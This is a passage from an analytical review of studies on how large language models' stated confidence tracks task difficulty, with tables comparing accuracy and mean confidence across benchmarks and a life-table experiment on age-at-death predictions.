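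Cacioli also took questions that an older model had got wrong with confidence of at least 70 percent and examined how the newer version answered them. Gemma 4 31B correctly answered 83 percent of the questions Gemma 3 27B had missed, but confidence on the rest fell by less than three points. Claude Opus 4.5 corrected only 35 percent of Opus 4.1's mistakes, but average confidence on the rest fell from 89 to 81 percent. Choosing questions where the older model was confident could produce a small drop by chance. However, the same selection produced no drop between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.7, so at least part of the drop between Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5 is probably real.

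A model can become better calibrated on a benchmark simply by making fewer errors. Gemma 4's stated confidence averaged 91 percent on the 32 questions that it got wrong but its predecessor got right. If it is equally confident when wrong on other tasks, its mean confidence will barely fall on a task where it makes many more errors.

### From school arithmetic to Humanity's Last Exam

*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) covers the widest range of difficulty in a single study. Ten models answered arithmetic problems from GSM8K, graduate-level science questions from GPQA Diamond, and expert-written questions from Humanity's Last Exam, which is intended to be extremely hard for AI. The study used all of GPQA Diamond and 128 questions from each of the other two.

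The study tested whether models decline to answer when mistakes are heavily penalized. Each prompt included a scoring rule: one point for a right answer, zero for declining, and a penalty of up to 100 points for a wrong answer. Mean confidence barely changed with the size of the penalty, so these figures are probably close to what an ordinary prompt would produce.

Wang and colleagues published mean confidence and ECE for each benchmark but not accuracy, which must be at least mean confidence minus ECE. On Humanity's Last Exam, where the models were heavily overconfident, this lower bound should be close to the true accuracy. The bound is 38 percent for Gemini 3 Flash and 4 percent for GPT-5-nano.

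The bound fails badly for GPT-5-nano on GSM8K, where it gives only 66 percent. The penalty scores allow a better estimate. If a model with accuracy $a$ answers every question under penalty $\lambda$, its average score, divided by $1+\lambda$ as in the study, is

$$\frac{a-\lambda(1-a)}{1+\lambda} = a-\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

The last term is the same for all models. GPT-5-nano scored 0.434 on GSM8K and GPT-5-mini scored 0.432. GPT-5-mini answered about 96 percent of the problems correctly, so GPT-5-nano must have too, although its stated confidence was 81 percent.

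For nine of the ten models, mean confidence fell as the benchmarks got harder, from GSM8K to GPQA to Humanity's Last Exam. The exception was Gemma 3n, a small model, whose mean confidence was 80 percent on GPQA and 88 percent on the much harder Humanity's Last Exam. Qwen3-Next fit the pattern by a margin of less than one percentage point, and its order reversed when Wang and colleagues averaged over only the larger penalties.

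Even where mean confidence ranked the benchmarks in the right order of difficulty, it fell much less than accuracy. From GSM8K to Humanity's Last Exam, accuracy fell by 59 to 98 points. Mean confidence fell by 6 points for Qwen3-Next, 11 for Gemini 3 Flash, 29 for GPT-5-mini and 30 for GPT-5-nano. The confidence slope, meaning the fall in confidence per point of accuracy lost, was therefore about 0.07 to 0.35.

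On the exam, four of the ten models had average stated confidence below the usual 80-to-95 percent range: GPT-5-nano at 51 percent, GPT-5-mini at 69, and Llama 4 Maverick and the reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3.2 each between 77 and 78. The other six averaged between 84 and 93 percent, although five of them answered only about 3 to 12 percent of the questions correctly. Even GPT-5-nano was overconfident by about 47 percentage points.

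Models whose confidence fell further also tended to separate right from wrong answers better within the exam. Wang and colleagues measured this by progressively discarding a model's least confident answers and averaging the accuracy of the remaining answers across steps. If confidence carries no information about correctness, the result equals overall accuracy. GPT-5-mini scored 26 percent on this measure, compared with an accuracy of about 12 percent. GPT-4.1-mini, whose stated confidence on the exam was 91 percent, scored 7 percent on both. This suggests that a low slope across benchmarks often comes from confidence being only weakly related to correctness on individual questions, and not only from confidence starting out too high.

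### Questions that are visibly unanswerable

Confidence can fall much further when a question is obviously beyond the model. For their ConfidenceBench test, ffrench-Constant and colleagues wrote 50 four-option questions of each of four types: mathematics, spatial reasoning, looking up a word in a well-known book, and "unknowable" questions, such as the color of a particular kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026. On the unknowable questions, the models usually stated 25 percent confidence, which is the chance of a random guess being right.

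The models were underconfident on the unknowable questions, because they guessed correctly far more often than one time in four. Even Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the worst-calibrated of the 15 models, was slightly underconfident on these. But it was severely overconfident on spatial reasoning and on word lookups, such as naming the fifth word of a chapter in a Harry Potter book. Its stated confidence was either about 25 percent or more than 80 percent on nearly every question. Claude Opus 4.6 used the whole confidence scale and was underconfident on all four question types.

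This result shows that some models can state very low confidence, but the prompt made it easy. The prompt defined 25 as guessing randomly among the four options, so a model only had to recognize that it was guessing and copy the number. The kiosk question is also easy to recognize as unanswerable. Wrong answers to spatial puzzles and science questions usually have plausible reasoning behind them, which may be why confidence stayed high on the puzzles and on Humanity's Last Exam.

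### Mean confidence beside accuracy

The table below lists 46 combinations of model and benchmark from these studies, in order of accuracy.

- "≤" marks a mean confidence recovered as accuracy plus ECE, which is an upper bound.
- "≥" marks an accuracy recovered as mean confidence minus ECE, which is a lower bound.
- "≈" marks the MMLU-Pro estimates and the accuracy worked out above for GPT-5-nano.

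The MSQA bounds also assume that accuracy was the same in the confidence run as in the main test. The table gives a range for Claude Opus 4.6 because the model was underconfident on every question type, so its mean confidence must be below its accuracy.

| Accuracy (%) | Mean confidence (%) | Model | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 83 | Claude Sonnet 4 | SAT reading |
| 98 | 83 | GPT-o3 | SciQ |
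| 98 | 76 | GPT-o3 | SAT reading |
| ≥ 97 | 99 | Gemini 3 Flash | GSM8K |
| ≥ 97 | 99 | Qwen3-Next (reasoning) | GSM8K |
| 97 | 92 | GPT-4o | SciQ |
| 97 | 92 | Claude Sonnet 4 | SciQ |
| 97 | 82 | GPT-o3 | LSAT logic |
| ≥ 96 | 98 | GPT-5-mini | GSM8K |
| ≥ 96 | 99 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | GSM8K |
| ≈ 96 | 81 | GPT-5-nano | GSM8K |
| 93 | 79 | GPT-4o | SAT reading |
| ≥ 88 | 94 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPQA |
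| 86 | 83 | GPT-o3 | BoolQ |
| 85 | 93 | GPT-4o | BoolQ |
| ≥ 85 | 100 | Gemma 3n | GSM8K |
| 84 | 92 | Claude Sonnet 4 | BoolQ |
| 83 | ≤ 91 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | ConfidenceBench |
| 80 | ≤ 90 | GPT-3.5, step by step | GSM8K |
| ≥ 77 | 86 | GPT-5-mini | GPQA |
| 77 | ≤ 83 | GPT-5 | ConfidenceBench |
| ≥ 76 | 91 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | GPQA |
| 76 | 69–76 | Claude Opus 4.6 | ConfidenceBench |
| ≥ 73 | 94 | Qwen3-Next (reasoning) | GPQA |
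| ≥ 59 | 68 | GPT-5-nano | GPQA |
| 55 | ≤ 90 | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | ConfidenceBench |
| 46 | ≤ 90 | GPT-3.5 | Professional law |
| 45 | 71 | Claude Sonnet 4 | LSAT logic |
| 45 | ≤ 79 | GPT-5.2 | MSQA |
| 39 | ≤ 98 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | MSQA |
| 38 | ≤ 95 | Doubao-2.0-Lite | MSQA |
| ≥ 38 | 89 | Gemini 3 Flash | Humanity's Last Exam |
| 36 | 86 | GPT-4o | LSAT logic |
| 29 | ≈ 90 | Phi-4-mini | MMLU-Pro |
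| 28 | ≤ 94 | GPT-3.5 | GSM8K |
| 28 | ≈ 98 | Mistral-7B | MMLU-Pro |
| ≥ 27 | 80 | Gemma 3n | GPQA |
| 26 | ≈ 93 | Qwen-2.5-7B | MMLU-Pro |
| 25 | ≤ 93 | Qwen3-Next | MSQA |
| 23 | ≈ 83 | Llama-3.2-3B | MMLU-Pro |
| 16 | ≈ 94 | Gemma-3-4B | MMLU-Pro |
| ≥ 12 | 69 | GPT-5-mini | Humanity's Last Exam |
| ≥ 12 | 86 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Humanity's Last Exam |
| ≥ 11 | 93 | Qwen3-Next (reasoning) | Humanity's Last Exam |
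| ≥ 4 | 51 | GPT-5-nano | Humanity's Last Exam |
| ≥ 3 | 88 | Gemma 3n | Humanity's Last Exam |

The list mixes exact figures with bounds, so it is safer to take averages only over results where the researchers published mean confidence itself. Michael and colleagues provide 44 such pairs, without HaluEval and the age-at-death questions, and Wang and colleagues provide 30. Grouped by accuracy, all 74 give:

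| Accuracy | Pairs | Average accuracy (%) | Average mean confidence (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or more | 33 | 96 | 91 |
| 70 to 90% | 19 | 82 | 91 |
| 30 to 70% | 11 | 48 | 82 |
| Under 30% | 11 | 13 | 79 |

From the top row to the bottom, accuracy falls by 83 points and mean confidence by 12, a slope of about 0.15. Confidence doesn't fall between the first two rows, though this may partly reflect which benchmarks are in them. The rows also contain different mixes of models, and nine of the 11 pairs in the last row come from Humanity's Last Exam. Still, 0.15 is within the range of slopes for individual models in both studies.

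### What differs between benchmarks besides difficulty

Some differences between benchmarks change confidence as much as difficulty does. The science and reading questions that Michael and colleagues used both have four options and nearly identical prompts, and average accuracy was 96 percent on one and 94 on the other. Yet all 11 models were less confident on the reading questions, by nine points on average, which is most of the 12-point fall in the last table. One possible reason is that reading questions often ask which option is best, so the wrong options also look partly right.

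The number of options also affects accuracy, because a model that guesses gets 50 percent on true/false questions, 10 percent on MMLU-Pro and almost nothing on open arithmetic problems. Some of the spread in accuracy between benchmarks therefore comes from lucky guesses rather than knowledge. The way models are asked for their confidence can vary too. Michael and colleagues asked for one number on the true/false questions but for a probability for every option on the other three sets, which may partly explain why confidence was highest on the true/false questions.

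Errors in the official answers make a model look overconfident. If a tenth of the answers in a dataset were wrong, a model that knew every true answer and stated 100 percent confidence would score about 90 percent and appear overconfident by ten points. Such errors could partly explain the results on BoolQ, where Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash both stated 99 percent confidence and got 85 percent right. They can't explain gaps of 50 points or more unless at least half of a dataset's official answers are wrong.

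Grading errors can also make a benchmark look harder than it is. Karmakar and Chatterjee asked their five models to reason step by step on a science benchmark, but the grading program still read only the first character of each reply. Measured accuracy dropped from 80 to 14 percent. When they graded the same replies properly, accuracy returned to about the old level. A researcher who missed the error would have wrongly concluded that the questions had become much harder and that the models' confidence had not fallen in response.

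The recorded confidence values can also be wrong. In the first version of Cacioli's study, the software filled in 50 whenever it couldn't find a confidence value, which happened on 980 of 1,500 questions for GPT-oss-120B. This made the model's confidence look almost uninformative, with an AUROC of 0.53, compared with 0.80 on its 518 genuine replies. Filled-in values can also distort mean confidence. If the genuine replies averaged 95 percent, the mean would fall to about 66, and the benchmark would seem to have made the model cautious.

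Training data and question selection affect accuracy in opposite directions. Michael and colleagues note that models have probably seen the answers to older public sets such as the science questions, which would raise accuracy there. ConfidenceBench's questions are private. Chen and colleagues tested their candidate questions on GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and Doubao, and flagged those that the models answered correctly in more than three runs. Reviewers could then revise or replace the flagged questions. As with the quiz questions in the human studies, this favors questions that models get wrong, including ones they answer with high confidence. This selection may partly explain the high confidence of DeepSeek-V3.2 and Doubao-2.0-Lite on MSQA.

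These problems matter more because the slopes are so low. At a slope of 0.15, accuracy would have to differ by 60 points to produce a nine-point difference in confidence, as large as the one between the science and reading questions.

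## Studies that grade difficulty by school level or by other models' errors

Benchmarks differ in subject, source and often answer format as well as difficulty. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (Xu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) kept the subjects the same and changed the level. It used high-school and college questions in physics, chemistry and biology from MMLU, and expert questions in the same subjects from GPQA, written by people who hold or are studying for PhDs. This gives nine sets of roughly 100 to 340 multiple-choice questions each. The main models were Llama-3-70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o, all from 2024.

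### Nine sets in three sciences

In the plain prompt, Xu and colleagues asked each model for an answer and its confidence in that answer. They published accuracy and expected calibration error (ECE) for these three models, so the table below gives the sum of the two as an upper bound on mean confidence.

| Set | Llama-3-70B: accuracy (%) | Mean confidence (≤ %) | Claude 3 Sonnet: accuracy (%) | Mean confidence (≤ %) | GPT-4o: accuracy (%) | Mean confidence (≤ %) |
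|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-school physics | 60 | 88 | 49 | 90 | 72 | 93 |
| High-school chemistry | 67 | 88 | 60 | 90 | 79 | 92 |
| High-school biology | 90 | 92 | 90 | 92 | 95 | 98 |
| College physics | 53 | 86 | 52 | 89 | 67 | 92 |
| College chemistry | 56 | 86 | 54 | 90 | 59 | 90 |
| College biology | 90 | 91 | 87 | 91 | 96 | 100 |
| Expert physics | 35 | 82 | 29 | 85 | 43 | 87 |
| Expert chemistry | 31 | 81 | 32 | 84 | 35 | 84 |
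| Expert biology | 54 | 84 | 47 | 87 | 69 | 89 |

Llama's accuracy falls from 90 percent to 31 percent, while its mean confidence falls only from 92 percent to 81 percent. The best-fitting confidence slope over the nine sets is 0.18 for Llama, 0.12 for Claude and 0.23 for GPT-4o. Confidence falls on the expert questions, but so little that all three models are overconfident by about 50 points on expert chemistry.

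These bounds are probably close to the true means on the hard sets. Xu and colleagues tested four more models and published their mean confidence, so we can check the method on 36 combinations of model and set. Accuracy plus ECE is within one point of the true mean in 34 of them. The exceptions are Llama-3.2-90B on high-school and college biology, where its accuracy was above 90 percent. On college biology, the sum is ten points too high.

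The same error could make the three slopes above too steep. If the true means for high-school and college biology were at the bottom of their possible range, the slope would be about 0.12 for Llama and GPT-4o, and zero for Claude. This error doesn't affect the four models with published means, whose slopes are 0.01 for Gemma 2 9B, 0.05 for Mixtral 8x7B, 0.06 for Llama-3-8B and 0.18 for Llama-3.2-90B. Gemma's mean confidence was between 97 and 100 percent on every set, including expert chemistry, where it got 30 percent right.

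Xu and colleagues plotted their results next to Moore and Healy's human data, where the slope was about 0.87, and concluded that models are less sensitive to difficulty than people. This comparison is a little unfair for the plain prompt, because the models rated one answer at a time while the people estimated a total score. People rating single answers had a slope of roughly 0.4, which is a fairer standard and still about twice the slope of the best models here.

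A second prompt follows the human experiment more closely. The model answered ten questions from one set and then estimated how many it had got right. GPT-4o's slope with this quiz prompt was 0.51, more than double its slope with the plain prompt. Llama-3-70B didn't benefit in the same way. On the seven sets other than high-school and college biology, its accuracy ranged from 36 to 65 percent, but the upper bounds on its mean confidence were all between 80 and 83 percent. It seems to have estimated about eight out of ten almost regardless of the questions.

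### Asking for confidence without an answer

The remedy Xu and colleagues propose is answer-free confidence estimation. The model sees ten questions and only estimates how many it could get right. In a separate prompt, it answers the same ten questions without mentioning confidence. The first prompt might read:

> Here are ten questions. Do not answer them. How many could you answer correctly? Reply with one number from 0 to 10.

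Mean confidence is the average of these estimates, divided by ten, and accuracy comes from the separate answers. The table compares this method with the plain prompt for the five models whose answer-free means are available. (GPT-4o's figures for the plain prompt come from the upper bounds.)

| Model | Slope, plain prompt | Slope, answer-free | Average confidence, plain prompt (%) | Average confidence, answer-free (%) |
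|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.23 | 0.78 | 91 | 80 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.06 | 0.37 | 83 | 72 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.05 | 0.32 | 89 | 82 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.01 | 0.23 | 99 | 84 |
| Llama-3.2-90B | 0.18 | 0.04 | 88 | 79 |

GPT-4o's slope rose to 0.78, not far below the human figure. Its mean confidence on expert chemistry was 51 percent, compared with at most 84 percent under the plain prompt. For Llama-3.2-90B, however, the method only lowered overall confidence. The model's mean confidence was 80 percent on seven of the nine sets and within about six points of that on the other two, so the model was less overconfident, but its confidence was also less informative about which sets were hard.

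Xu and colleagues describe the confidence of Llama-3-70B and Claude 3 Sonnet as relatively flat, and single out GPT-4o as the model whose slope became steeper. Their published accuracies and ECEs don't support this. They imply that with the answer-free prompt, Llama's mean confidence was at most 51 percent on expert physics and at least 78 percent on high-school biology. Even with the least favorable value within the bounds for every set, the slope is at least 0.34 for Llama and 0.39 for Claude. Both are well above the slopes for the plain prompt, so the method seems to have made confidence more sensitive to difficulty in all three main models.

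The published average ECEs for Claude and GPT-4o also appear to be swapped. Recomputing the averages from the nine sets gives a drop from 33.2 to 13.8 for Claude, from 23.2 to 13.2 for GPT-4o and from 27.0 to 14.5 for Llama-3-70B. The 58 percent reduction that Xu and colleagues report for GPT-4o is therefore Claude's, and GPT-4o's is 43 percent. A lower ECE doesn't require a steeper slope, since Llama-3.2-90B's average ECE also fell, from about 26 to 23, while its confidence became flatter.

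The answer-free prompt changes the plain prompt by having the model estimate a total for ten questions instead of rating one answer, and by not having it answer first. The quiz prompt makes only the first change. For GPT-4o, the slope was 0.23 with the plain prompt, 0.51 with the quiz prompt and 0.78 with the answer-free prompt, so each change accounts for about half of the improvement. The answer-free slope changed little when the questions were in random order (0.77) or when each prompt had five questions (0.73).

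Xu and colleagues hypothesize that working out an answer takes up most of the model's processing, so it gives a typical confidence value, whereas a model that only has to judge the questions can take their difficulty into account. They leave testing this to later work. Another possibility is that ten questions from one set indicate the kind of test more clearly than a single question does. Neither explanation accounts for the results from Llama-3.2-90B.

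Xu and colleagues also ran a small test without answer options, using GPT-4o and 100 questions from each of two sets. With the plain prompt, it got 74 percent right on Natural Questions, with a mean stated confidence of 77 percent. On SimpleQA, a much harder set of short factual questions, it got 31 percent right, but its mean confidence was higher, at 87 percent. With the quiz prompt, mean confidence was 78 percent on both sets. With the answer-free prompt, it was 75 percent on Natural Questions and 25 percent on SimpleQA, where accuracy was 36 percent. One of the SimpleQA figures must be a misprint, because the reported ECE of 6 is smaller than the 11-point difference between mean confidence and accuracy. If the ECE and accuracy are right, mean confidence was between 30 and 42 percent, still far below that on Natural Questions.

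Answer-free confidence also changes with the persona a model is told to adopt. When Xu and colleagues had the models answer and estimate their scores as a person of a given race, gender and age, Llama-3-70B and Claude became underconfident for every group, though their accuracy hardly changed. The models also gave higher estimates for an expert than for a layperson, again with little change in accuracy. This gap between expert and layperson is weaker evidence of bias than it looks, because the confidence prompt asked how many questions a layperson could answer, and a low number is a reasonable reply.

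### Difficulty as the share of other models that fail

Bao and colleagues measured a question's difficulty by the share of other models that got it wrong, rather than by school level, which describes what is hard for students. They tested which signals from a single model track that share. Their main tests used eight models with 8 to 70 billion parameters and 500 competition problems from each of two math collections, HARP and E2H-AMC.

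For each model under study, they computed task difficulty from the errors of the other seven models. Including the model's own mistakes would have raised the difficulty ratings of the tasks it got wrong, so a model whose confidence fell only before its own mistakes would have seemed to detect difficulty.

They compared several signals. For stated confidence, they asked the model for a number from 0 to 100, or for one of five labels from "very sure" to "very unsure". In a separate prompt, they asked how hard the problem would be for a strong AI model, on a scale from 1 to 5. They never asked for a solution in these prompts, and in some they told the model not to solve the problem. They therefore measured stated confidence without an answer, as Xu and colleagues did, but for one question at a time.

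The best-performing alternative was to reword a problem and see whether the answer changed. Each problem had seven rewordings with the same meaning, such as a different order of the given facts, equivalent notation or a translation into Chinese. Seven answers make 21 pairs, and

$$\text{inconsistency} = 1 - \frac{\text{number of pairs with the same answer}}{21}$$

On one HARP problem, Qwen3-8B answered A three times and E twice, and gave two replies with no readable answer. Of the 21 possible pairs among these seven replies, four match (three pairs of As and one pair of Es), so inconsistency is 1 − 4/21, or 0.81. The model answered the original wording correctly, but the problem had a difficulty of 0.75.

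The table gives the average rank correlation between each signal and difficulty. Bao and colleagues aligned the signs of all the signals, so a positive value for stated confidence means that confidence was lower on harder problems.

| Signal | HARP | E2H-AMC |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the solution | 0.573 | 0.489 |
| Answer changes under rewording | 0.532 | 0.557 |
| Variety among repeated answers | 0.509 | 0.508 |
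| Self-rated difficulty | 0.466 | 0.390 |
| Stated confidence, number | 0.386 | 0.293 |
| Stated confidence, label | 0.291 | 0.338 |
| Token entropy | 0.236 | 0.262 |

Token entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probabilities over possible next words, averaged over the whole solution. Stated confidence follows difficulty a little better than token entropy does, but less well than the model's behavior does. Small differences between rows mean little because the averages cover different numbers of models: four or five for the three prompted signals, four each for rewording and repeated answers, and eight each for length and token entropy. The difference between stated confidence and answer changes is 0.15 to 0.26, which is probably too large to come from the choice of models alone.

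Rewording takes more work than asking for stated confidence, because each problem needs seven extra solutions and the new versions have to be written and checked. Its correlation may also be partly due to unreadable or unfinished replies, which count as disagreement and could be more common on problems that need long solutions.

A rank correlation doesn't depend on the slope, so a correlation of 0.3 to 0.4 is consistent with both the small slopes Xu and colleagues found with the plain prompt and the larger ones they found with their answer-free prompt.

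Noise in the difficulty measure also lowers these correlations. Bao and colleagues split the eight models into two groups of four in every possible way and compared the groups' difficulty rankings. The typical correlation between the two rankings was 0.82 on E2H-AMC but only 0.46 on HARP. A standard correction for this noise would raise the correlation for numerical confidence on HARP from 0.39 to about 0.5 and barely change the one on E2H-AMC.

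### Problems the model got right

Leaving a model's own errors out of the difficulty measure doesn't fully separate its confidence in an answer from its sense of difficulty. Models tend to fail on the same problems, so a signal that only predicted one model's mistakes would still correlate with other models' mistakes. Bao and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only the problems that the model under study had answered correctly. That group contains none of the model's own mistakes, so any remaining correlation must have another source.

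The correlation for answer changes was 0.42 on HARP and 0.55 on E2H-AMC, where it was almost the same as for all problems. The correlations were 0.48 and 0.59 for solution length, and 0.15 and 0.13 for token entropy. Lucky guesses could explain part of the correlation on HARP, which is multiple-choice, because a model that guesses right on a hard problem would probably give other answers when the wording changes. Lucky guesses are much less likely on E2H-AMC, where the model has to produce the answer itself, yet the correlation there is higher. Among problems the model got wrong, the average correlations were much weaker, at 0.18 for answer changes and 0.21 for length.

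The figures for this analysis don't include stated confidence, so they don't show whether a model that gets two problems right states less confidence on the one that other models find harder. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) instead held difficulty for other models constant and tested whether stated confidence still separated a model's right answers from its wrong ones. The AUROC averaged 0.74 over nine benchmarks and four models, so stated confidence must also reflect something specific to the model's own attempt. This information is more useful for estimating a model's accuracy on a task than other models' failures, which matter only to the extent that the model shares them.

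Bao and colleagues also tested three models on MMLU, ProofWriter (logical deduction from a list of facts and rules) and SQuAD (questions about a passage of text). Answer changes correlated with difficulty in all nine combinations of model and task, at 0.24 to 0.48. The correlations for the prompted signals were also positive, but smaller and less consistent. Token entropy sometimes fell as difficulty rose. Difficulty for each model was based on the other two models' errors, so a question could only score 0, 0.5 or 1. Such a coarse measure probably lowers all the correlations, and they aren't directly comparable with those for mathematics.

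Models may rate difficulty accurately mainly for the hardest tasks. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) had models rate the difficulty of tasks on a graduate economics exam and compared the ratings with how often each model solved the tasks. The models used the whole rating scale and recognized the very hardest tasks as hard, but their ratings of the other tasks barely tracked their own success rates. If stated confidence behaves the same way, it will distinguish a nearly impossible set of tasks from the rest, but not a moderately hard set from an easy one.

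### What holding the subject fixed leaves open

Confidence responds weakly to difficulty even within one subject, which rules out the explanation that differences in models' usual confidence between subjects hide the effect of difficulty. In the plain-prompt results of Xu and colleagues, Llama-3-70B's accuracy fell by an average of 32 points from high-school to expert level within a subject, while its mean confidence fell by 7, a slope of 0.21. The slope was 0.18 for Claude and 0.23 for GPT-4o. These values are close to the slopes over all nine sets.

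School level is only a rough guide to what models find hard. With the plain prompt, Xu and colleagues' seven models did better on college questions than on high-school questions in the same subject in six of 21 comparisons. Mixtral, for example, got 51 percent of college physics questions right and 44 percent of high-school physics questions. That is the largest of the six differences and only slightly more than one standard error, so any of them could be due to chance. Still, a model whose confidence stayed the same or rose slightly between high-school and college biology may have made no mistake, because the college questions may have been no harder for it. The change of subject often mattered more than the change of level. For example, Llama got 90 percent of college biology questions right and 60 percent of high-school physics questions.

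The expert questions also come from a different dataset than the others, which matters most for the answer-free prompt. This prompt lowered GPT-4o's mean confidence by 7 to 18 points compared with the quiz prompt on the three GPQA sets, but changed it by no more than 4 points on any of the six MMLU sets. On the MMLU sets, GPT-4o's slope was 0.23 with the plain prompt, 0.45 with the quiz prompt and 0.51 with the answer-free prompt. Most of the benefit of leaving out the answers therefore depends on GPQA. GPT-4o's confidence may have fallen there because the questions were hard, or because their style resembled a graduate-level test. In the second case, its confidence could stay high on difficult questions that look like ordinary ones.

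## A controlled experiment: predicting age at death within a margin

Michael and colleagues avoided such differences in style and source with LifeEval, a question set whose questions all have the same form. The prompt gives the model a person's sex and an age the person has reached. The model guesses the person's age at death and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. A narrower margin makes the question harder and changes nothing else. The set has 808 questions, which is the number that two sexes, four margins and 101 starting ages would give.

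### The true probability of a guess

Nobody knows when a particular person will die, but life tables show how many people in a population die at each age. Michael and colleagues scored each guess by its probability of being within the margin, using the 2022 figures in the Social Security Administration's *Actuarial Life Table*. For a guess $k$, a margin $r$, a starting age $a$ and a sex $s$, the score is

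$$p(k,r\mid a,s)=\sum_{i=k-r}^{k+r} S_i(a,s)\,q_i(s), \qquad S_i(a,s)=\prod_{j=a}^{i-1}\bigl(1-q_j(s)\bigr)$$

where $q_i(s)$ is the probability that someone who reaches age $i$ dies within a year, and $S_i(a,s)$ is the probability that someone aged $a$ lives to age $i$. The formula adds up the chances of dying at each age within the margin.

One sample question in the paper concerns an American man who has lived at least 25 years, with a margin of 5 years. The sample reply guesses 78 and states 35 percent confidence. Of 100,000 boys born, 97,963 reach 25, 64,379 reach 73 and 35,557 reach 84. The number who die between the ages of 73 and 83 is therefore 28,822, and

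$$p = \frac{64{,}379-35{,}557}{97{,}963} = 0.294$$

The reply is overconfident by about 6 points. It also isn't the best possible guess, since 85 would have a 34.7 percent chance of being within 5 years. Michael and colleagues define a question's difficulty as 1 minus this best achievable probability, so the difficulty here is 0.65. The same calculation for the other margins gives:

| Margin (years) | Chance for a guess of 78 (%) | Best guess | Chance for the best guess (%) | Difficulty |
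|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.1 | 85 | 9.9 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 29.4 | 85 | 34.7 | 0.65 |
| 10 | 54.7 | 83 | 58.8 | 0.41 |
| 20 | 85.8 | 77 | 86.0 | 0.14 |

Difficulty also depends on the starting age. For a man who has reached 90, the best guess of his age at death has a 47 percent chance of being within one year, because few ages at death are still likely.

### Confidence at the narrowest and widest margins

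With a margin of 1 year, the 11 models stated 34.2 percent confidence on average, while the true probability was 9.6 percent. With a margin of 20 years, they stated 80.5 percent, while the true probability was 92.0 percent. They were overconfident by about 25 points on the hardest questions and underconfident by about 12 on the easiest, a pattern called the hard-easy effect.

Between these two margins, mean confidence rose by 46.3 points and the true probability by 82.4, so the average confidence slope was about 0.56. That is almost four times the slope of 0.15 across ordinary benchmarks, but well below the slope of 1 that would indicate full tracking.

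Chance errors in measured accuracy can't explain this result, because the score is a probability from a table, not a count of right and wrong answers, and each question's difficulty is fixed before any model answers it. Random error in the stated confidence could explain part of it, because confidence can't go below 0 or above 100 percent, which cuts some errors off. If a model's stated confidence were the true probability with a random error of 20 points up or down, it would average about 15 percent at the narrowest margin and 86 percent at the widest. The models actually averaged 34 and 81 percent, so there must be another cause.

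### The hard-easy coefficient

To compare models, Michael and colleagues fitted a straight line to each model's overconfidence on each question:

$$\text{overconfidence} = \text{constant} + h \times \text{difficulty}$$

The coefficient $h$ is how many points overconfidence rises for each point of difficulty. Suppose a model's score falls by one point whenever the best achievable score does. If its confidence also falls by one point, overconfidence stays the same and $h$ is 0. If its confidence doesn't change, overconfidence rises by one point and $h$ is 1. Under this assumption, the confidence slope is $1-h$.

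The assumption about scores seems reasonable. The best achievable score averages 56.8 percent over all questions, and every model except Llama-3.1-8B averaged between 53 and 55 percent. In the example above, guessing an age of 78 at every margin scores 78 points higher at the widest margin than at the narrowest, compared with 76 points higher for the best guesses.

| Model | Class in the paper | Coefficient $h$ | Implied confidence slope | Mean confidence (%) |
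|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning | 0.053 | 0.95 | 57 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Reasoning | 0.092 | 0.91 | 53 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Reasoning | 0.180 | 0.82 | 53 |
| GPT-o3 | Reasoning | 0.189 | 0.81 | 54 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Chat | 0.192 | 0.81 | 64 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Reasoning | 0.327 | 0.67 | 50 |
| GPT-4o | Chat | 0.604 | 0.40 | 60 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Chat | 0.782 | 0.22 | 64 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Chat | 0.874 | 0.13 | 72 |
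| Llama-3.1-8B | Chat | 0.941 | 0.06 | 60 |
| Claude Haiku 3 | Chat | 0.996 | 0.00 | 80 |

All 11 coefficients are positive, so every model shows some hard-easy effect, but its size varies widely. Claude Haiku 3 stated about 80 percent on average and its confidence didn't change with difficulty at all, while DeepSeek-R1's confidence followed difficulty almost point for point. Average confidence doesn't reveal this difference, since Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-R1 are only three points apart in mean confidence but near opposite ends of the table.

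The average coefficient is 0.168 for the reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and 0.732 for the chat models. The average correlation between stated confidence and the true probability is 0.94 for the reasoning models and 0.48 for the chat models. A correlation of 0.48 would still be somewhat useful for ranking questions, but it is an average over very different models, and Haiku 3's correlation must be close to zero.

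### Reasoning models and chat models

Gemini 2.5 Flash is the exception among the chat models, but it was probably misclassified as one. Basu Mallick and Kilpatrick (2025, *Gemini 2.5*) describe all of Google's Gemini 2.5 models as thinking models, with thinking off by default only in Flash-Lite. Gemini 2.5 Flash was therefore reasoning at length unless Michael and colleagues switched thinking off.

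The two Claude Sonnet models are probably misclassified in the other direction. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Extended thinking*, these models reason at length only when a developer turns the feature on, and it doesn't work if the developer changes the temperature, the setting that controls randomness. Michael and colleagues set the temperature to 0 for every model except GPT-o3. So the Claude models probably wrote only the short explanation that the prompt requested from all 11 models, and their coefficients were still only 0.180 and 0.327.

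Release date separates the models more cleanly than the paper's two classes do. The six models from 2025 have coefficients of 0.33 or less, and the five from 2024 have coefficients of 0.60 or more. The difference between the classes may therefore come partly from general improvements in newer models. The best evidence that reasoning itself matters is the comparison between DeepSeek's V3 and R1, because DeepSeek trained both from the same base model and released them about a month apart. The coefficient was 0.782 for V3 and 0.053 for R1.

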